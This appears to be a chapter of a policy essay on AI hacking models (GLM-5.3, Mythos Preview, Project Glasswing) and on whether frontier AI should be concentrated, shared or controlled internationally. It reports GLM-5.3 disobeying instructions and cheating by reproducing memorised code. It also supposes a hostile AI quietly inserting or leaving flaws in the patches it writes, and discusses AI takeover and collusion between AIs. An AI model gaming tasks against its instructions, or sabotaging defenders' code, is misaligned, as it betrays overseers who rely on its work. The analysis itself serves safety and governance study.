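The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). If Irregular gave it the same number of attempts at each attack, it succeeded in at most about 23 per cent of its attempts. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2 per cent of its attempts on Irregular's tests.

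By the autumn, an open model had come very close to Mythos Preview but had not matched it on every measure. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, probably had not matched it by December either, because Moonshot had removed hacking data from the Kimi model. A defender would be unwise to wait for an exact match, since GLM-5.3 could already build working attacks on Firefox. The useful part of the buffer therefore lasted about five months, less than any forecast in the table.

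The jump apparently didn't give defenders extra time. One likely reason is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, so it didn't have to wait for general progress. Other developers can also learn what to aim at from a public warning like Anthropic's.

Z.ai added its own short buffer by holding back the weights for two weeks. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Fixing a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview also takes about two weeks on average.

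### How much got fixed in time

The best public record covers open-source software, which anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 possible flaws by 22 May. By then it had reported 1,596 of them to 281 projects, and those projects had fixed 97, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic explained that developers usually get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained.

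Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted again nearly five months into the project, around when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Anthropic now had 26,153 findings and had reported about 2,500 of them. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed, but its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity couldn't explain the difference.

On these figures, developers had fixed between 0.8 and 1.6 per cent of the findings in time, or between 8 and 17 per cent of those reported to them. The 90 days had passed for every flaw reported by 22 May.

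The low shares partly reflect weak findings. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 reports, more than the ledger listed as fixed. Of the flaws that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. The figures also leave out flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, such as the 271 that Mozilla fixed in Firefox. Companies can fix their own code very quickly. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

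Open-source projects fixed flaws much more slowly. Between the two counts, Anthropic's total of fixed flaws rose by a little over 20 a week. At that pace, the remaining reports would take more than a year and a half to clear. About 23,000 more findings hadn't reached anyone who could fix them, and from the end of August criminals could use GLM-5.3 to look for the same flaws.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports of flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Giving them Mythos Preview earlier would have helped only if the model also took over some of the checking and repair; otherwise they needed more people. Anthropic has begun supporting a project that helps maintainers sort through reports, and many Glasswing partners now use the model to write patches as well as find flaws.

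### Who counts as a defender

Anthropic decided who got Mythos Preview. By early June it had picked about 200 organisations, at most 0.1 per cent of the hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers it expected would need the most advanced tools.

The selection made sense as a way to protect many people quickly, since one repair to a popular browser reaches all its users. It does less for a small country whose water company runs control software from a local supplier, because the company gets the browser update but nobody looks for flaws in the software that runs its pumps. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that governments and large companies around the world were clamouring for access by May. Most volunteer maintainers received lists of flaws but not the model that found them.

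However, each new partner gives attackers another way they might gain access to the model, which is why Anthropic requires partners to meet security standards first. A small clinic or a lone volunteer would find those standards hardest to meet. A service that checks their code and sends back tested repairs might be more useful to them than access to the model.

Toner's wider kind of preparation could also reach people no AI company selects. In late June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries called on organisations in general to prepare. Lawfare took this to mean that the agencies no longer thought such hacking abilities could be limited to well-meaning users. But attackers adapt faster. A critic of open release told The Next Web that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

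### Defending without trusting the leader

Project Glasswing depended on Anthropic wanting to help defenders, but Buterin's reply is meant to hold even if the leading company is selfish or its AI is hostile.

Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. Defenders can have a new ability before human criminals do, but if the attacker is the leading AI, it has each new ability first and defenders have to catch up.

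Early access could even help a hostile AI. If a model like Mythos Preview were secretly hostile and wrote patches for the world's most important software, it could deliberately leave a flaw unpatched or add a new one. Nothing suggests that Mythos Preview did this. Another developer's model might catch some omissions, unless it shared the first model's blind spots or intentions.

Buterin would equip defenders in other ways. He supports initiatives such as Public AI, which treat AI as a public service, so that the people who run essential infrastructure have the tools to act quickly. He also recommends open bug-finders and AIs that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. With all of these in place, no company could deny a defender access to AI.

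Defenders who rely entirely on open models gain independence from the leader, but they would usually get new abilities later and lose their head start over criminals. A public project that ran GLM-5.3 on its own chips would have had something close to Mythos Preview about five months after the first Glasswing partners, and on the same day as any well-funded criminal. People with ordinary computers would wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year.

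A public project could recover the head start by getting early access to closed models and using them to check software on behalf of volunteers and small countries. A public body would then choose whom to help, but it would still depend on the developers for access. If it had access to several developers' models, no single company could shut it out. To be fully independent, it would have to train a model near the frontier itself, which takes far more money and computing power than running GLM-5.3.

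Running an AI locally doesn't make it loyal either. In a separate set of Irregular's tests, researchers told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code it had memorised, but it repeatedly did so to reach the right answer. This failing is modest compared with Agent-4's, but the owner of a local AI would have to detect it without a developer monitoring the system. Pogorelec reports that Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably such a model obeys restrictions before giving it more freedom. Few towns or households could do that testing themselves, so most would need someone they trust to do it for them.

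## Should frontier AI be concentrated, shared among a few or released openly?

Most people's safety depends partly on who controls the strongest AI systems. Some people want a single government-backed project to control them, and others want developers to publish everything they learn. Those who want few people to have the best AI often worry most about terrorists, while those who want many to have it often worry more about dictators.

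### One project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that an official American commission has suggested a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Supporters of a single project point out that no domestic rival could overtake it, so it could pause for safety work when it needed to. The government would also have only one organisation to protect from spies, and pooling the country's chips might lengthen its lead over China.

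Davidson and a colleague examined these claims in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means AI that can do any mental work a human can. They agree that a merger would reduce domestic racing, but regulation could do some of that too. Competition also has benefits, because companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

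The effect on China is harder to predict. China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan to cut off America's supply of chips. And if the US government had justified the project as a way to beat China, pausing would be politically difficult, even with a longer lead.

Forethought mainly worries that people could misuse the project to seize power. Someone inside it might train the AI to be secretly loyal to one person, and no rival company would have the skill and the motive to expose this. The project would also have less reason to sell its best AI to the public. The government could write rules against all this, for example by letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them. But the project could abandon those rules later because, unlike a company with competitors, it wouldn't have to keep selling good products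 to survive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could grow into a world government without anyone planning it.

Forethought's best guess is that a single Western project would do more harm than good, although it stresses how uncertain this is. The answer depends heavily on the chance of an AI takeover, and the paper puts the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent. Suppose that a single project would cut the chance of takeover by a tenth but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship by 3 percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. If the chance of takeover starts at 10 per cent, the project removes 1 point of takeover risk and adds 3 points of dictatorship risk, so it does more harm than good. If it starts at 70 per cent, the project removes 7 points and does more good than harm. Two people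 who accept all of the paper's arguments about dictatorship could therefore still disagree about a single project because they disagree about the chance of takeover.

### A few companies at about the same level

Keeping several companies close in capability preserves the checks that a merger would remove. Forethought suggests making the leader sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If it grows 30-fold a year, as in the earlier estimate, competitors could buy a model about eight months behind the leader's best.

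This rule would work better than a promise to publish weights after a fixed delay if AI progress sped up. If progress became ten times as fast, the same tenfold difference would amount to about 25 days. However, regulators would have to know how good the leader's unreleased models were, and competitors would be buying copies of the leader's AI, including any hidden goals it had.

Close competition also leaves less time for safety work, as Kokotajlo argued. Bostrom pointed out in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that some of this work may be possible only once the AI is nearly finished, so a careful company might have to pause at that point and let a rival overtake it.

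The more companies compete, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent with three companies, 65 per cent with ten and 96 per cent with thirty. To avoid this problem while keeping several companies, Forethought suggests requiring each to get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

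### Publishing the research

Bostrom's paper is mainly about a more radical kind of sharing, in which developers publish their code and discoveries as they go. He expected this to be good for the economy in the short run and to make it less likely that a small group would capture the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave that second reason for founding OpenAI, arguing that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

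If everyone had the same algorithms, whoever had the most chips would lead. Bostrom pointed out that this would favour existing governments and wealthy companies over an unknown group that happened to make a breakthrough. Some people may prefer that, but it would not distribute power equally.

He also anticipated Buterin's hope that several AIs would hold each other in check, but was sceptical of it. He noted that competition among modern humans did nothing to save the other human species. AIs built from the same published code might share a flaw. Even a stable balance among them might leave people like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, looking for protection from whichever great power seemed likely to win.

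Bostrom's worry about racing applies less to Buterin's position than to Musk's, because Buterin doesn't want openness to speed up the frontier. A company that publishes a model's weights some months after the leaders reached that level tightens the race between them much less than a leader that publishes its latest discoveries. The delayed release also gives the public much less protection against the leader.

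A promise of openness gives little assurance if the developer can drop it. Bostrom considered a policy of publishing early research but keeping the dangerous final stages secret, which would avoid making the race closer at its most dangerous point. But a developer free to stop publishing then could keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself.

### Armouring the sheep or hunting the wolves

Bostrom makes his strongest argument against spreading dangerous technology widely in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anybody could have made them from glass, metal and a battery.

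Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary enough that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of humanity or more than halves world output for over a decade.

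If one person in a million would use such a weapon, about 8,000 people worldwide would do so. Persuading half of them not to would still leave 4,000, and Bostrom guesses that it would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. If the weapon were easy enough to make, the police would therefore have to stop people before they act. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device around the neck that sends video and sound to an AI. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

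Buterin prefers protecting potential victims to hunting down attackers, partly in response to this argument. He thinks universal surveillance needs a single dominant power, and that without one, states would see each other's security measures as threats. Kokotajlo argues that people sometimes have no choice but to hunt down attackers, as they do with murderers. His point would apply to a weapon as easy to make as the one Bostrom imagines.

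Bostrom and Buterin disagree less than it may seem. Like Buterin, Bostrom wants inventors to put protective technologies first, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He says it is an open question whether his hypothesis is true, and he deliberately leaves out most of the arguments against surveillance. Buterin supports a treaty on the most advanced AI hardware, which would be a limited way of stopping dangerous actors rather than only defending against them. Inspecting large datacentres is much less intrusive than watching everyone, but it works only while dangerous AI needs large datacentres. That need is less certain now that Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fairly modest computing power.

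### International control

Kokotajlo wants countries to control AGI jointly. He accepts that this would create one dominant power, but only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. Bostrom similarly uses *singleton* for a world with one decision-making body at the top, which could represent billions of people or a handful. So someone can want a singleton to prevent races and wars while opposing rule by a small group.

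Noah Weinberger, who studied political science, objected in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a binding resolution. He thought agreements between middle powers such as Canada and the European Union were more likely. Such agreements would do little to restrain OpenBrain or DeepCent. An agreement between the United States and China would avoid the veto and cover the countries with most of the chips.

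Buterin warns that armed forces will try to exempt themselves from a hardware treaty, and that a treaty that left only the military free to advance could make things worse. But being able to verify that hardware has not been tampered with would help inspectors enforce a treaty and help defenders secure their own computers.

A more ambitious plan is for governments to build the AI jointly. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty for such a project. Members would have less reason to race each other, but everyone would again depend on one project being well run.

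### Deterrence between states

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, don't expect rivals to accept one country's superintelligence project. A superpower that saw another close to building superintelligence would have reason to sabotage the project, because it would fear losing a war or fear that its rival would lose control of the AI. They call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

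A state could begin by spying, then have an insider spoil the training data, then openly hack a datacentre's cooling system or a nearby power station. Bombing the datacentre would be close to the last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues think no country can prevent all of this. Building a datacentre underground would take three to five times as long, and spies could still get in. They recommend that states tell each other in advance how they would escalate, and put datacentres far from cities.

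They call their plan the "Multipolar Strategy", but only the great powers would have comparable AI. They want states to track advanced chips, guard the most capable models' weights and keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. They think attackers have a strong advantage in biology and in hacking infrastructure, so they reject the argument for releasing the best American weights openly. Buterin shares their fear of a single winner but would leave much more AI in the hands of ordinary people.

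*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that deterrence could lead to war. If AI companies became very good at stopping hackers and spies, a frightened government would have only missiles left. Security strict enough to prevent the theft of Agent-2 could therefore make deterrence more dangerous. The failed American cyberattacks on DeepCent in AI 2027 are an early sign of this danger.

MAIM also requires a rival to notice the danger in time. The scenario's takeoff lasts nine months, and much of the progress comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. Even a well-informed rival might not act if its government trusted an AI that was secretly cooperating with the other side's AI.

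The table gives a rough judgement of each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Takeover by one AI | Collusion between AIs | Misuse | Racing | Power grabs by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | Easier to pause, but no domestic rival can stop its AI | Copies of one model may cooperate | Easiest to limit | Little at home, perhaps more with China | Greatest danger |
| A few companies | A trustworthy rival could resist | Possible, less likely if designs differ | Companies can monitor customers | Intense | Rivals can expose wrongdoing |
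| Open release | Many people have AI, but few have enough chips to resist | Shared code may mean shared flaws | Hardest to limit | Most intense if leaders publish their latest research | Hardest for a small group to monopolise AI |
| International control | Easier to pause, but a joint AI might have no rival | Depends on how many AIs members build | Members can restrict access | Least, if inspections work | Depends on who controls the institution |
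| Deterrence between states | Sabotage may stop a project that rivals can see | Little protection once governments trust their AIs | States try to keep AI from terrorists | Slower near superintelligence, with a risk of war | Hinders world domination, but not a coup at home |

### What governments were doing in late 2026

US AI companies still compete, but the government has become more involved in deciding who can use their best models. Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the first users of their strongest hacking models themselves. In July the White House began to dictate which organisations got access to new models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. An official denied that the White House approves companies' releases. If such control grew, the companies could remain legally separate while one government decided who benefited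 from all their models, which would weaken one of the main checks on a power grab.

President Trump signed an order in June that allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before their release. The testing rules that followed in August are voluntary and exempt American open-weight models, according to American media cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). They cover closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, probably including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the rules.

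The exemption is odd from a safety point of view, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. The exemption matters less while American open models are well behind, and Xinhua reports that the government may test them later if their abilities jump. The exemption also doesn't mean that open models are a national priority. Stan (2026) reports in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left them off its list of 15 critical technologies.

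Washington hadn't banned Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, Zhou (2026) describes narrower steps, including bans on government purchases and efforts to strengthen American open models. American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic, for instance, now stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's reasoning. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help after weights are published, but only at certain chokepoints. Chips are one, since a model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of them.

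Chinese leaders have publicly favoured openness. Chow's newspaper reported that Xi Jinping called for it in July, while American officials were accusing Chinese companies of copying. These statements, like the Chinese companies' model releases, are weak evidence of what Beijing would do with a clear lead.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excuses developers of freely licensed open models from some paperwork. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether the weights are open or closed. DeepSeek-V3-Base, trained with about a third of that number of operations, would fall below the threshold. The threshold becomes less useful as algorithms improve. If they become six times as efficient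 each year, matching a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take fewer than 3 × 10^23 in 2026.

### Pacing the frontier

In the most prominent new proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

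Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company, with the access an employee would have, to check whether it keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with governments helping where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting the evaluators. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers supported Amodei's call, but policymakers' reactions were mixed.

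In November, Amodei (2026) added an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He also wants America to keep restricting chip exports while it talks to China. The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Export controls matter to this plan because a slower leader is easier to catch. If American companies halved their pace, a Chinese company four months behind that kept its own pace would catch up in eight months. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. A follower that relied on copying American models would slow down as well, so the plan's success depends partly on how much of China's progress is independent. Buterin would welcome a smaller gap, provided the follower's AI was trustworthy.

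Anthropic has an interest in rules that preserve the present leaders' position, and Amodei insists that pacing need not take away their commercial advantage. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Measures with support from several sides

Nearly all of these writers want outsiders to know more about what AI companies are doing. Buterin favours regulation that makes companies more transparent, Forethought suggests outside oversight of the leader, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to be able to see into each other's datacentres. Bostrom thinks developers should share their safety methods and be open about their goals. He is less sure about revealing how capable their AIs are, since this helps society prepare but may make rivals race harder.

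People who disagree about much else support slower progress. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and safer still in thirty. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary moratorium as unenforceable, but they hope the threat of sabotage would postpone superintelligence. Better defences are also popular, partly because they are useful however many companies build AI.

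The main exception is a hands-off position that Hendrycks and colleagues describe and reject. Its supporters oppose mandatory testing because it might slow American companies and let China win. They also oppose controls on chip sales because they think such controls would concentrate power and could lead to a world government. They share Buterin's fear of a single ruler and his belief that defence can win, but not his wish to slow down.
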